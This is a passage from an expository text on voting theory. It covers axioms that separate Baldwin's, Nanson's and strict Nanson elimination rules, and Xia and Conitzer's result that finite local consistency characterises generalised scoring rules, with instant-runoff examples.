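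2. In the pair of ballots abc and bac, c trails a and b equally. By neutrality, c alone is last, or a and b are, or all three are. If c were not alone, a would be last here, and likewise in the pair acb and cab. Two copies of the pair abc, bac and one of the pair acb, cab have the sums 6, 0 and −6, the same as three copies of the ballot abc. So a would be last on the ballot abc, which weak faithfulness forbids. Therefore c alone is last.
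3. Now suppose a leads b and c equally but is last. Add a group in which a trails both by the same amount, where a alone is last by step 2. Then a alone would be last in the union. But all sums there are zero, so everything ties.
4. Finally, suppose a has any positive sum but is last. In a copy of the profile with b and c exchanged, a is last too, so it is also last in the two combined. There, however, it leads b and c equally, which contradicts step 3.

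A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other alternative, so the sum of its margins is positive in every round. No rule that meets the five conditions can eliminate it. Consistency is therefore compatible with electing the Condorcet winner when consistency applies only to last place.

If Borda totals alone determine each elimination, removing only alternatives with totals at or below the average is also necessary for electing Condorcet winners. Adding a suitable cycle can make any alternative with an above-average total a Condorcet winner without changing the totals, so a rule that removed such an alternative would sometimes remove a Condorcet winner.

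### What separates the three rules

The five conditions do not determine how many alternatives to eliminate in each round. Every rule they allow eliminates all alternatives with sums up to some cut-off between the lowest sum and zero, although some ways of setting the cut-off violate bottom consistency. Baldwin's rule eliminates as few alternatives as possible and Nanson's as many as possible.

| | 5 acb, 4 bac, 2 cba | 1 abc, 1 bca |
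|---|---|---|
| Borda totals for a, b, c | 14, 10, 9 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Average | 11 | 2 |
| Baldwin's rule | b, then a, then c | a and b tied, then c |
| Strict Nanson rule | a, then b and c tied | a and b tied, then c |
| Nanson's rule | a, then b and c tied | b, then a and c tied |

In the election with 11 voters, Baldwin's rule removes only c, and b then beats a by six votes to five. The other two rules remove b and c together, so a wins.

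Goto and Nakada find axioms that select each rule:

- Baldwin's rule follows if no other alternatives may join the shared losers, as in the original form of bottom consistency.
- Nanson's rule follows if an alternative that is level with every other in pairwise votes must always be last. In the election with two voters, a is such an alternative.
- The strict Nanson rule follows if such an alternative may be last only when everything ties, and if alternatives that survive the opening round in both groups also survive it in the union, unless the union ties everything.

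Baldwin's rule violates this last requirement when the 11 voters are combined with 11 others whose ballots are the same except that a and c are swapped. In each group b has 10 points and survives the first round, because one rival has only 9. In the union a and c have 23 points each and b has 20, so b is eliminated first. The same happened to a under instant runoff in the 26-voter example.

Instant runoff satisfies all the axioms for Baldwin's rule except cancellation. If two voters have the ballot abc, two have cba, one has bac and one has cab, every pairwise margin is zero, but instant runoff eliminates b, which only one voter ranks first. Cancellation thus separates Baldwin's rule from instant runoff, just as it separates the Borda rule from plurality.

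### Finitely many classes of profiles

Another way to weaken consistency is to keep applying it to winners, but to fewer pairs of groups. Xia and Conitzer's *Finite Local Consistency Characterizes Generalized Scoring Rules* considers rules that always elect exactly one alternative and break ties in a fixed way. Such a rule is *finitely locally consistent* if all profiles can be divided into finitely many classes so that whenever two profiles in the same class have the same winner, their sum is also in that class and has that winner.

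The condition rules out little unless the number of classes is finite. With infinitely many classes, each profile and its copies could form a separate class, and every homogeneous rule would satisfy the condition.

Xia and Conitzer prove that an anonymous rule is finitely locally consistent exactly when it is a *generalised scoring rule*. Such a rule works in three steps:

1. Each ballot contributes a fixed list of k numbers, which need not belong to particular alternatives.
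2. The rule adds up the lists of all voters.
3. The winner depends only on the order of the k totals, including ties between them, and not on how far apart they are.

An ordinary scoring rule converts each ballot into one number per alternative, while Copeland's rule uses one number per ordered pair (x, y), equal to 1 if the ballot ranks x above y and 0 otherwise. Comparing the totals for (x, y) and (y, x) shows which alternative has a majority over the other. Maximin and ranked pairs are also generalised scoring rules, as is Bucklin's rule, which is based on the smallest k such that some alternative is in the top k on more than half of the ballots.

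Instant runoff with three alternatives needs nine numbers. Three are the first-place counts when all the alternatives are present, and the other six are the two first-place counts for each of the three pairs that can remain. With ten alternatives it needs 5,110 numbers, far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible ballots. Each district could report these totals instead of its ballots, and the combined totals would still determine the winner.

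Such rules are finitely locally consistent because profiles can be grouped by the order of their k totals, and there are only finitely many ways to order k totals. Adding two profiles from the same class preserves that order, and therefore the winner.

The proof of the converse uses the same geometry as Young's 1975 proof. Within a class, the profiles that elect a given alternative form a convex cone. Hyperplanes separate these cones, and the weights of these hyperplanes give the numbers in the lists.

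The condition still excludes some rules. Dodgson's rule, which elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner, fails because it is not homogeneous. Gendler's rule from the previous section is homogeneous but also fails. Its weights depend on how many voters belong to each cycle, so the boundary between a's region and b's region is curved and cannot be formed from finitely many hyperplanes.

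### Two classes for instant runoff

With three alternatives, we can divide the profiles according to which alternative wins and which goes out first.

| Winner | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | c goes out first | b goes out first |
| b | a goes out first | c goes out first |
| c | b goes out first | a goes out first |

If two profiles in the same class have the same winner, the rule also eliminates the alternatives in the same order for both. It then eliminates them in that order for the sum of the profiles, so the sum is in the same class and has the same winner. Only comparisons within a row matter, so we could swap the two entries in any row.

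In the 26-voter example, both groups elect a, but one eliminates c first and belongs to class 1, while the other eliminates b first and belongs to class 2. The condition therefore allows their union to elect b. The same example shows that a single class is not enough.

Xia and Conitzer call the smallest sufficient number of classes the *degree of consistency*. It is 1 for scoring rules and (m−1)! for instant runoff with m alternatives, which is the number of orders in which the winner's rivals can be eliminated. With ten alternatives that is 362,880 classes, whereas five or six are enough for Bucklin's rule. The degree does not measure how often a rule violates consistency in practice, because that depends on how often groups with the same winner fall into different classes.

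### Points in each round or in each class

Every rule that eliminates alternatives by repeated scoring, with ties broken in a fixed way, is a generalised scoring rule, because the totals for all possible rounds can be put into one list. The converse is false, since Copeland's rule and maximin are generalised scoring rules but not elimination rules of this kind.

Under bottom consistency and bottom independence, each remaining alternative still has its own total in every round, and the rule eliminates the one with the lowest total. Under finite local consistency, sums over the ballots still separate the winners within each class of profiles, but a sum may be for a pair of alternatives or for something harder to interpret.

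This difference affects which rules further axioms can single out. Cancellation and weak faithfulness are enough to single out Baldwin's rule among the rules that eliminate by scoring. The generalised scoring rules include Copeland's rule, maximin, ranked pairs and Baldwin's rule, which all depend only on the margins and elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so neither cancellation nor the Condorcet condition distinguishes between them.
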